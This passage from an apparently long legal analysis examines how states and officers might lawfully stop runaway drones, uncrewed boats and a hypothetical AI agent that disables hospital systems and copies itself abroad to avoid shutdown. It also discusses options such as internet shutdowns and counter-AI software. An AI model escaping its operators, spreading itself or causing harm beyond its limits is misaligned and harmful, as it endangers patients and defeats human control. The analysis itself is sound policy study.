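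The ruling still matters for drones, because falling wreckage can kill bystanders who are as innocent as any passenger. The objection to shooting is weaker than in the case the court decided, since these deaths aren't certain and the person shooting can often wait until the drone is over open ground. But shooting a drone down over a packed square would come close to that case. A pilotless air taxi would raise the original problem again, because it may well have passengers.

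### Following a drone or bringing it down

Bringing a drone down rarely reveals who sent it. According to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), the pilots of drones over Germany often cannot be traced, and experts suspect Russia is behind many of the flights. Following a drone home or locating the source of its control signals could identify the operator and prevent the next flight.

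Under American law, local officers can track a drone if they have a reasonable basis to anticipate a risk, but they need a sign of current danger to jam or shoot it. They may not use these powers solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, so an officer can't let a dangerous drone keep flying just to build a case. Officials acting for the armed forces should identify or warn the operator before acting when practicable, but they can skip this if it would endanger people, let the operator escape or allow evidence to be destroyed.

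The danger of waiting to act against a drone depends on where the drone is, so officers can mark their deadline on a map. Suppose they detect a drone two kilometres from a crowd, approaching at 15 metres a second, and want it to fall at least 300 metres short. They have 113 seconds. If a warning takes 30 seconds and bringing the drone down takes 20, about a minute is left for watching and deciding. Once the drone is over the crowd, shooting it down may be worse than leaving it in the air, and the officers may have to follow it until it leaves.

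A takeover can preserve both options, because landing the drone intact also preserves its memory. But it won't always work, because a drone flying a route stored in advance may need no control signal, leaving officers nothing to hijack and no transmission to trace. The gentler steps on the American list achieve less as machines become more autonomous.

The closure of Gatwick, a large airport near London, shows how much disruption can follow when nobody can find the operator of reported drones or safely shoot them down. Staff closed the runway just after 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, after reports of drones. They reopened it at about 3 a.m. but closed it again within the hour after further sightings. The police searched for an operator but did not shoot, citing the risk of stray bullets. The army brought in specialist equipment the next day, and flights resumed at about 6 a.m. on 21 December,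 about 33 hours after the first closure. The disruption affected roughly a thousand flights and 140,000 passengers.

Closing the runway was a reasonable first step, since it removed the people most at risk and gave the police time. But it was very expensive, nobody recovered a drone, and the police ended their investigation the following year without identifying a culprit. Some of the sightings may have been mistaken, and in those cases an officer with a jammer and full authority to use it would not have helped.

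German law also still has gaps. In August 2026 the Greens asked the Bundestag for uniform national rules on drone defence. Their motion, *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), cites a case earlier that month involving military explosive.

### Uncrewed vessels and state immunity

At sea, an official may face a machine that belongs to another government. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. A foreign navy can board it only in a few situations, such as suspected piracy, or under an agreement between the states. Warships have complete immunity from every other state, as do ships that a government owns or operates solely for non-commercial service.

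These rules come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose drafters assumed that ships had people on them. The convention defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and disciplined crew, so an uncrewed boat does not fit that definition well. The category of government ships has no such requirement. But the convention never defines "ship", and whether a small underwater device counts as one is debatable. The US Navy holds that uncrewed craft on exclusively government, non-commercial service are immune.

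China tested that position on 15 December 2016. The *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Gliders move by changing their buoyancy and measure the water's temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat, which took one of the gliders. The *Bowditch*'s crew asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it.

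The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel. China's defence ministry replied that its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships. That explanation might justify picking the glider up, but it hardly justifies keeping it after its owner had made radio contact. China returned it on 20 December, five days after taking it.

Iran gave a similar reason in 2022 for seizing American sail drones, small uncrewed boats powered by wind and sun that the US Navy was using for surveillance. On the night of 29 August, a Revolutionary Guard ship took one in tow in the Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived, and the Iranians cut the drone loose about four hours later. On 1 September an Iranian warship took two more in the Red Sea because, Iran said, they endangered shipping. It released them the next morning while American destroyers stood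 by.

No court ruled on any of these seizures. The strongest American argument is that the craft, whether or not they were ships, were government property, which a foreign navy has no general right to confiscate. The Chinese and Iranian argument has some appeal in the abstract, since an unlit boat drifting through a shipping lane can sink another vessel. But if an unsupported claim of danger were enough, any navy could take any uncrewed craft it wanted to inspect.

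A narrower rule could require the navy to contact the owner first, and to act only if the owner can't regain control before a collision. This rule would have excluded the 2016 seizure, because the owner was close enough to make radio contact immediately, but it would still have allowed a navy to stop a runaway boat. Whether a state may use force against an attacking foreign vessel is a matter of self-defence, which has its own stricter conditions.

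### Three minutes in a California harbour

On 23 June 2025, the US Navy lost control of an uncrewed boat in an American harbour. Because the Navy owned the boat and the harbour was American, neither immunity nor jurisdiction would have prevented the US from stopping it.

In the first report, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the accident happened at about 3:28 p.m. in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. An "inadvertent command" had started the engine of an uncrewed boat under tow, which accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The spokesperson did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

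Katrina Manson gives the fullest account in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled…* (2026). The uncrewed boat was supposed to stay in neutral until it was well out at sea, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but a line still tied it to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and overturned the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned back towards him at speed, for reasons nobody has explained.

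The captain had no way to take control of the boat. Another captain, who was towing a different drone, steered his vessel between the man and the oncoming machine, and a third towboat pulled the man out. He had no serious injuries.

The three minutes run from the start of the malfunction to the end of the rescue. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a drone that capsized a tug after escaping human control for "only three minutes", but in Manson's account the capsizing happened within those minutes, and she doesn't say when anyone regained control. Hehir credits the rescue to the Coast Guard, while the Navy spokesperson credits emergency responders. DefenseScoop's sources confirm that the Navy asked the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help, so perhaps they took over after the towboat had reached the man being rescued.

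The second captain was right not to wait for an order, but the people on the water had no switch to stop the drone boat. The drone boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their mode, which make a repeat less likely. As Manson describes them, though, neither change would let a towing captain stop a boat that had already started moving.

TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes another test weeks later, in which one uncrewed boat stalled and a second ran into it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris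 told Manson that the operator who caused the June accident was not its employee.

### What makes rapid delegation work

Legislators can trust an officer with a jammer because the decision is limited. It concerns one drone, which the officer can usually see or follow on a screen, over a known place in the country whose law gives the officer the power. If the drone is a threat, bringing it down ends the threat. A mistake usually results in a broken drone, and the American military statute lets its owner claim compensation.

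An autonomous drone meets these conditions just as a remote-controlled one does, even if it has fewer weak points. The officer needs to know only where the drone is heading and what it might hit, not how its software works or what goal it is pursuing.

The conditions begin to fail when the danger lies in software that many machines share. If a faulty update sends a whole fleet off course, shooting down one drone leaves the rest flying, and somebody has to contact the company that sent the update. Software on rented servers is even harder to stop. Nobody can see the hospital agent approaching, and its activity may look like a customer's ordinary traffic. Stopping the machine it runs on does not stop a copy elsewhere, which may be in a country where the officer has no powers.

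The damage from a mistake is also harder to limit with a data centre than with a drone. An officer at a stadium can judge the risk from falling debris by looking at what is beneath the drone. Disconnecting a data centre from the network cuts off service to every customer, and a police officer outside has no similar way to learn which hospitals depend on its servers.

Part of the American arrangement could still work for a single rented machine that investigators have located. A senior official could approve the conditions and the method in advance. A trained engineer at the data centre could then decide when a customer's machine met those conditions, suspend only that machine, and report the reasons afterwards. If the agent were in one building in the same country, this would cut the authorisation step in the hospital timeline from 72 hours to minutes. If it had already copied itself abroad,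 the engineer would have no authority over those copies.

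## Force in another country without Security Council approval

Suppose a firm in state C rents servers in state B and runs an AI agent on them. The agent breaks into hospital networks in state A and disables patient records, laboratory systems and medication pumps. Several patients die. State A traces the agent to the data centre in B, where A's police and courts have no power.

In the earlier hospital timeline, State A has 27 hours to get permission or settle on a legal ground for acting without it. If it takes longer, the agent will copy itself to other countries before anyone stops it.

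### Asking the host state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility that courts often treat as a statement of customary law. Under Article 20, an act by A that would otherwise breach its duties to B is lawful if B consents to it and A stays within the limits of that consent. If B lets A's engineers into the building to disconnect one machine, that consent does not allow them to copy other customers' data.

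B must consent freely, before A acts, and through someone entitled to speak for the state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can normally give this consent, and a defence or interior minister can probably consent to matters within the ministry's remit. A local police chief can send officers to the data centre but can't invite foreign soldiers in. B's constitution may also require a parliamentary vote before foreign troops enter. If a minister gives permission without that vote, B may later call it invalid.

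Usually, though, A doesn't need to send anyone, because B can send its own police to the data centre. B is sovereign there, so this raises no question under the Charter. Consent tends to be the quickest lawful route mainly because A has to persuade only one government, which already has people near the machine. The data-centre company can also suspend the customer voluntarily, and international law doesn't stop A from asking it to do so.

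Two hostage rescues from the 1970s show the difference that consent makes. In 1976 Israel rescued hostages at Entebbe without asking Uganda, whose president was helping the hijackers. Israeli troops killed Ugandan soldiers, and the Security Council debated the raid without adopting a resolution. In October 1977 hijackers landed a Lufthansa airliner at Mogadishu. West Germany persuaded Somalia's president to admit its police commandos, who stormed the plane less than a day after it landed. Somalia agreed within hours because senior politicians negotiated directly and both governments wanted the same outcome, whereas ordinary requests for legal assistance often take months.

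The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime helps somewhat. It requires each member state to keep a contact point open day and night, through which A could ask B to preserve the server's data immediately. But the treaty is about collecting evidence for prosecutions and doesn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown. Even if B's officials are eager to help, they may need a court order under their own law. If A reaches B's foreign minister in 3 hours, permission arrives in time when a judge takes another 20 hours, but not when the judge takes 30.

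State A can also ask State C, which has authority over the firm, to order the firm to close its account with the data-centre company. The firm can do this from its own office, without any official entering B. The agent may have changed the passwords by then, so A should ask B and C at the same time.

The request itself carries a risk if B is behind the attack, because it warns B that A has found the server.

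### Whether damage by software is an armed attack

If B refuses or doesn't answer, A's lawyers will turn to self-defence, which requires an armed attack. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and judged gravity by "scale and effects". Most governments that have published a view apply the same test to cyber operations, in effect comparing the results with those of a bomb. Terranova writes in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* that most would accept that cyber operations trigger self-defence if they kill a number of people, seriously injure people or significantly damage property.

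Under that test the deaths in A's hospitals count heavily, but A may struggle to prove that the agent caused them. In 2020 ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance, and the patient died after a longer journey to another city. Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide and concluded that the patient would probably have died anyway. Pumps that stop in the middle of an infusion would be much clearer evidence.

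Governments have also been reluctant to use the term "armed attack" for cyberattacks on hospitals. The WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017 and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Britain and the United States publicly blamed North Korea that December, but neither called it an armed attack. If the agent had only locked A's billing systems, few states would accept that A could respond with force. France is a partial exception, since it has said that considerable economic damage might be enough.

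The agent's case is also difficult because nobody meant to attack A. In a 2003 judgment on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed its earlier attacks specifically at the United States, which suggests that an accident doesn't qualify as an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought only scale and effects mattered, not intention. They added that a victim of unintended damage would find it hard to show that force was necessary. The second view seems better, because A's patients are in the same danger whatever anybody intended, and the requirement of necessity already protects a state that is trying to correct its mistake.

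### Who is responsible for the attack

Attribution is the legal question of whether a state is responsible for what a system did. A may trace the agent to B without establishing that B was involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND crisis exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and identifies attribution as a key need in shaping the international response.

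| What happened | Responsible state | Force open to state A |
|---|---|---|
| B ordered the attack | B | Self-defence against B, if the harm is grave enough |
| B's own defence system malfunctioned | B, unless a reasonable mistake excuses it | Hard to justify once B is shutting the system down |
| The firm lost control, and B doesn't know | None | None under the orthodox view |
| The firm lost control, and B knows but won't act | Perhaps B, for failing to act | Self-defence only under a disputed doctrine |

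#### An attack that B ordered

The first row is the simplest case. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. This still applies when the state uses an autonomous agent. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, treats such software as a tool that people use to achieve effects, with no separate legal status. If B's intelligence service told the agent to cripple A's health system, B is responsible even though no official picked the individual hospitals.

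#### A system that malfunctioned

Suppose instead that B's military runs an automated cyber-defence system, which misclassifies traffic from A's hospitals as an attack and disables the hospitals. The act counts as B's because B's military runs the system. Whether B broke the law depends on how much care international law requires, and neither the Charter nor the Commission's articles specify this.

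On a strict reading, Article 51 permits force only if there really was an armed attack, so B is at fault however careful it was. The more lenient reading excuses an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. Its main precedent is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that an American warship mistook for an attacking fighter and shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States argued that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments appeared to agree.

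If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, B should have to prove that it made one, because only B has the records. It would need to show that it trained the system on enough good data, tested it in realistic conditions and against other states' autonomous systems, and protected it from tampering. The separate plea of *force majeure*, which covers unforeseen events beyond a state's control, is unlikely to help, because few militaries could claim today that they didn't foresee a malfunction. The plea also fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the event.

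These arguments settle who pays for the damage but matter less to A's decision whether to strike, because self-defence is meant to stop an attack, not punish one. If B reports the error and is visibly shutting the system down, A has no need to strike, even if B was grossly careless. B should therefore contact A immediately and hand over technical evidence, including any sign that a third party had corrupted the system, because A may otherwise attack a state that was itself a victim.

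Two malfunctioning systems can also start a fight that neither government chose. For example, one underwater drone approaches another and switches on its sonar. The second jams the sonar, the first classifies the jamming as hostile and fires a warning shot, and the second fires missiles in response. Each drone did what its designers intended, but the designers failed to foresee that it would meet another drone.

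#### A system that nobody controls

In the original case, the firm has lost control and neither government knew. B hosts the servers and C is where the firm is registered, but neither state is responsible on that basis alone. B's position may change once A tells it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Some governments doubt that this is a binding duty in cyberspace. Even so, A should send B its evidence early and record when it did, because what A can lawfully do next may depend on whether B knew.

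Whether an armed attack must come from a state has long been disputed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in resolutions about terrorism, but in a 2004 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state against another. Many governments now accept that an armed group can also carry out an armed attack.

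An agent that has escaped its operator fits the Charter's model even less well than a terrorist group, which has members and leaders who choose to attack. If Haataja is right that software is a tool, an escaped agent is a tool that nobody is using. No court has treated one as the author of an armed attack. The best argument for allowing A to use force anyway is that it would otherwise have fewer rights against an escaped agent than against terrorists who did the same damage. The strongest objection is that the force would land on B, which has done nothing wrong.

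### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some states claim a right to use force against a non-state attacker in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks traces the idea to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act against enemy forces sheltering in a neutral state that failed to stop them. Terranova finds versions of it in the justifications given by South Africa for its actions in Zambia in 1980, Israel in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey in Iraq in 1996, and the United States for killing Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The United States used it again to justify its strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria. Other governments, including Mexico's and Brazil's, have objected, and no international court has endorsed the doctrine.

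The usual signs that a state is unable to stop an attack suit attacks by a guerrilla group in a border region. Terranova lists the host state's efforts to prevent attacks, the pattern of past incidents, its response to them, its general record of obeying international law, and its resources. An agent that began its attack two days ago leaves hardly any record to judge. A and B would instead dispute whether B can act in time. If B's judge needs 30 hours and A has only 27, A will say that B is unable to stop the agent, even though B's government is plainly functioning. A would then be setting B's deadline from its own estimate of the agent's speed, which B can't check.

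Terranova predicts that emerging technology will make this worse for the poorest countries, which are the least able to combat AI on their territory and would lose their sovereign rights most often. She would prefer to fix this by dropping the word "unable". A state could then still act against a host that refuses to help, but not against one that lacks the means.

That works better for a located server than she might expect, because once A has supplied the address and the evidence, a police officer in B can unplug the machine with little expertise. Her rule works less well if B's government has collapsed and nobody can give consent, or if B keeps promising to act and does nothing. A workable version would require A to share its evidence, offer technical help and state how long it believes B has to act. If B then refuses both to act and to accept help, A can reasonably call it unwilling.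 A would also have a record of these steps to show the Security Council when it reports what it has done.

### How imminent the danger must be

A needs to ask whether an attack is imminent if it finds the agent before the first attack, or if the hospitals have recovered and the agent is preparing to attack again, but not while the agent is disabling hospitals.

The orthodox rule allows self-defence against an attack that is under way or about to begin. Lawyers usually trace it to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster said Britain had to show a need so urgent that it left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Some modern lawyers would also call an attack imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. On that view, A could act in hour 47, just before the agent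 copies itself abroad, even if the next attack on a hospital is a week away. This is a sensible adjustment for software, but it depends on A knowing when the agent will spread.

Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go much further. They would let an embodied AI system, one with a physical form, authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. In their proposal, the AI decides on the use of force rather than being its target. They begin by arguing that if a state must first suffer losses, or wait until its enemy's intentions are unmistakable, its response may be little more than retaliation.

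Force must be a last resort, but years before an attack there are normally many other options. Grimal and Pollard answer that the AI could apply the test to the future moment instead of the present one. In their example, a system in 2021 assesses a threat that may not materialise until 2029. Like a chess engine, it calculates every move in between and establishes that force will be the last resort by then. It also forecasts the aftermath, and may act early if that would do less harm overall. They are mostly concerned with propaganda and other influence campaigns, and they call their position highly provocative.

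The chess comparison is the weak point because a chess engine works with fixed rules and complete information about the board, while a forecast made in 2021 can't establish that no diplomat will find a peaceful solution before 2029. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is accurate. Suppose A's system screens 10,000 foreign agents, ten of which will one day attack hospitals. If it correctly flags 99 per cent of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 110 agents, of which about 100 are harmless. Other states also couldn't check a secret forecast, and any of them could claim to have one.

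Grimal and Pollard are right that people can die if a state waits to act. But that risk is a better argument for disconnecting the system early with B's consent than for using force early, because B can reverse the disconnection if the forecast was wrong.

### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

If A can't show an armed attack, international law leaves it two narrower grounds for breaking a rule it owes to B.

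A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking international law. State A might suspend state B's landing rights under an aviation treaty, or enter the server remotely and halt the agent. Under the International Law Commission's articles, A must first call on B to meet its obligations. A should normally also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may skip both steps in an emergency. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must end as soon as B complies. Suspending a rented machine is far easier to reverse than wiping its disk.

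All this assumes that B has broken the law. A host that never knew about the agent has not done so, so A can take countermeasures against B only after B has learned of the attack and breached a binding duty by failing to act.

Countermeasures may not involve armed force, because Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility preserves the Charter's ban. In 2003 Bruno Simma, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in a separate opinion that a state facing a hostile act short of an armed attack could respond with limited military measures. The court has not adopted his view, and few governments have endorsed it.

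The plea of necessity fits the case of an uncontrolled agent better because it doesn't require B to have done anything wrong. This plea is distinct from the necessity that self-defence requires. Under Article 25, A must be protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, by the only means available, without seriously harming an essential interest of B. A also cannot rely on the plea if it contributed to the danger.

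The Commission's own example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground outside British waters in March 1967 and began leaking oil towards Cornwall. After attempts to contain the spill failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested. The precedent is useful for a runaway vessel on the high seas, which resembles an abandoned tanker, but much less useful for a data centre, which stands on another state's territory and has staff inside.

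A plea of necessity would almost certainly fail for a missile strike. Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility rules out the plea for breaches of peremptory norms, the small group of rules from which states may never depart, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among them. Some argue that a small, brief operation isn't aggression and might escape this exclusion. Belgium pleaded necessity, among other grounds, for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the argument.

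The plea is much more promising for a remote operation that stops one machine, because the patients are in grave danger and B loses very little. The hard condition to meet is that the operation be the "only means" of averting the danger. If B's police would have unplugged the machine in time, A's plea fails, even if acting alone was quicker and easier. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether A must compensate B for the damage.

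### Choosing the means

A state acting in self-defence may use only the force it needs to stop the attack, and the force must be proportionate to that aim. If several options would be equally effective, the state must therefore choose the least destructive. In the three-state case, A can choose between a remote operation, a raid and a missile.

A remote operation does the least damage. Governments disagree about whether it would need a legal excuse. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of international law against every intrusion into another state's computers, while France takes a much stricter view of its sovereignty over its networks. Haataja concludes that the legality of such operations generally depends on the nature and extent of their effects. He is wary of letting software carry them out automatically, because a counterattack requires complex legal and factual judgements,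 and a wrong one could escalate the conflict.

Breaking in may also take longer than the 27 hours A has, and the agent may notice the intruder. Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, reached Iranian computers that had no network connection and interfered with the speed of uranium centrifuges. The attack was precise, but it took long preparation, and the program still spread to machines outside Iran.

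A raid would let A's forces switch off one machine and preserve its memory, at the risk of a gun battle with B's police. A missile avoids that risk but can't hit only one customer's machines.

#### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the next day Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. The strikes show what explosives do to a data centre, but they set no precedent for stopping a runaway agent, because Iran was not responding to a malfunction.

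Drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage. Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Three large Emirati banks, the ride and delivery company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake reported disruption.

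Early accounts described the disruption as local and limited, which was true compared with Amazon's past worldwide software failures. But on 30 April Amazon still expected the restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that the company listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted that week.

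Destroying the data centre might not stop the agent. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing one data centre matters little, because others in the same zone take over. After the strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. If the firm in state C had set up its agent in the same way, the cloud provider's systems could restart it elsewhere after a missile strike, a problem an engineer would avoid by suspending the account.

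#### Whether the data centre is a lawful target

A missile strike would also be subject to the law of armed conflict. Hostilities between A and B are an international armed conflict, in which each side may attack only military objectives. As Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains, a building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

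Iran claimed that the sites served the American military. The Revolutionary Guards said that Amazon hosted US military work in Bahrain, and Lawfare reports a further claim that the targets ran intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms that these buildings had a military use. Iranian state television gave a different reason, saying that the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish a target's role before attacking it.

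Under this rule, the data centre is probably a military objective if B's armed forces run the agent as part of a campaign against A. If nobody controls the agent, it is hard to see what military action the building contributes to. A might then have no lawful target for a missile strike, even if everyone accepted that it had a right of self-defence. No court has considered the point. A could argue that a machine killing patients in A is as dangerous as an enemy weapon, but the definition requires a contribution to military action, which danger alone does not establish.

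Even a building that is a valid target may hold thousands of innocent customers' data. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military objective and don't weigh damage to its civilian parts separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would require A to weigh the loss of civilian servers against the military advantage and to use a more precise method if one is feasible. Just Security mentions cyber operations against particular servers as a possible alternative to bombing. On either view, A must consider injuries to staff and damage to neighbouring buildings.

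Strikes on data centres also make further strikes more likely. Lawfare reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, after which Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of technology sites in the region as suitable targets. UNIDIR warns that cloud services spread military work across borders, so an attacker may be tempted to strike in neutral countries far from the fighting. A state trying to stop a runaway agent with copies in a dozen countries would face the same temptation.

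### Three options for a worldwide emergency

If the agent has already spread around the world, A may have no single building to disconnect. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures the United States might take alone, quickly and with global reach. He assumed an AI that threatened the survival of the US government and human well-being on a vast scale, a far graver emergency than the attack on A's hospitals.

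#### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse could do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI.

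One explosion produces a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

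The pulse is very unlikely to pass any test of necessity while a narrower option exists. It would damage dozens of countries that had not attacked anyone. Vermeer himself thinks that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better if the targets are known.

#### An internet shutdown

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. In the first, the largest network carriers would all stop announcing the routes that data follows. The US government would need to control nearly all of these carriers, and most are probably based abroad.

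The second would disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is the more practical choice because nine of the twelve organisations that run the servers have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. In the hospital case, that delay is half the time before the agent spreads. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without the directory.

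The third method is to disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would still get through, because the world has more than 1,000 exchanges, and satellites and private links bypass them.

Each method would slow the AI's spread but leave it on the machines it already occupies, and responders would have to remove it without the internet. Hospitals everywhere would also lose services, so state A would inflict on other countries much the same harm it was trying to stop.

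#### A counter-AI

The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" program would spread the same way but find and delete the AI. Both would be narrow tools with little or no freedom to choose their own goals.

This would be more selective than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but it remains speculative. The program might fail against a sophisticated opponent, damage the machines it enters or escape its makers' control. State A would also be sending self-copying software into computers in countries that had not consented. If the program then disabled a hospital in state D, the harm would come from software that state A had sent.

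## How long Security Council authorisation takes

A UN Security Council decision would spare state A most of the arguments about armed attacks, responsible states and imminence. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can act against a danger that nobody intended. In the three-state hospital case, it could order state B to disconnect the server or authorise A to do so by force, but A has only 27 hours to get that decision.

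### From the request to the vote

Getting a Council meeting is easier than getting authorisation. Under *Chapter I* of the Council's rules of procedure, the president must call a meeting if any Council member asks for one, or if another UN member brings a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council, so A doesn't need a seat. Council members keep permanent representatives in New York and can meet within hours, though some may object to the haste. The United Nations record of Council practice for 2000 to 2003 mentions a request for an urgent meeting that drew several complaints about its timing.

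The Council must then determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, describes this as a political decision. Members have extended "threat to the peace" beyond wars between states to terrorism, the spread of weapons and pandemics. In September 2014 they applied it to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which no government or armed group had started. That decision is a better precedent for a runaway agent than any invasion, because A would have to show that the agent is dangerous but not who is to blame.

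The COVID-19 pandemic is a less encouraging precedent. The Council adopted its first COVID-19 resolution on 1 July 2020, 112 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The United States and China spent much of that time arguing over whether the resolution should mention the WHO.

Drafting can be quick if the text is narrow. According to the handbook, what the Council "decides" is binding, whereas what it "calls upon" states to do is a recommendation. To permit armed force, the Council usually authorises "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". A would do better to seek a modest sentence in which the Council decides that B shall disconnect a named machine, preserve its memory and report back within hours. This would need no troops, and B would be legally bound to comply.

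B's police would still need powers under B's own law. Britain has had a statute since 1946 that lets the government apply the Council's non-military measures by executive order. In a country with no such statute, the police may have to wait for a judge even after the Council has voted.

A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member, though a permanent member may abstain without blocking it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on enforcement under Chapter VII. If B is a permanent member, it can therefore veto an order against itself. This is a realistic possibility. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* notes that the two leading powers in AI development are the United States and China, both of which are permanent members.

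The Security Council has no troops of its own to send when it authorises armed force. The United Nations' *Chapter VII* was meant to provide them. Article 43 obliges members to make forces available under special agreements, and Article 45 requires them to hold "immediately available" air contingents for urgent action. No state has ever concluded such an agreement, so the Council can only permit willing governments to use their own forces, and those governments decide when to start.

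### Five authorisations

The table shows day counts for five cases in which the Council authorised an armed operation. For Korea and Kuwait, the count starts at the invasion. The other crises grew gradually, so their starting dates are more arbitrary. For Libya, the count starts at the first large protests in Benghazi; for Mali, at the first rebel attack in the north; and for Haiti, at the government's request for foreign help.

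| Case and starting date | Crisis to first resolution | Crisis to authorisation | Authorisation to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 25 June 1950 | About 1 day | About 3 days | 7 days to the first American ground combat; US aircraft were already in action |
| Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Same day | 119 days | 49 days, to the air campaign |
| Libya, 15 February 2011 | 11 days | 30 days | 2 days, to the first air strikes |
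| Mali, 17 January 2012 | 170 days | 338 days | 28 days, to the first African troops |
| Haiti, 7 October 2022 | 14 days | 360 days | 267 days, to the first Kenyan police |

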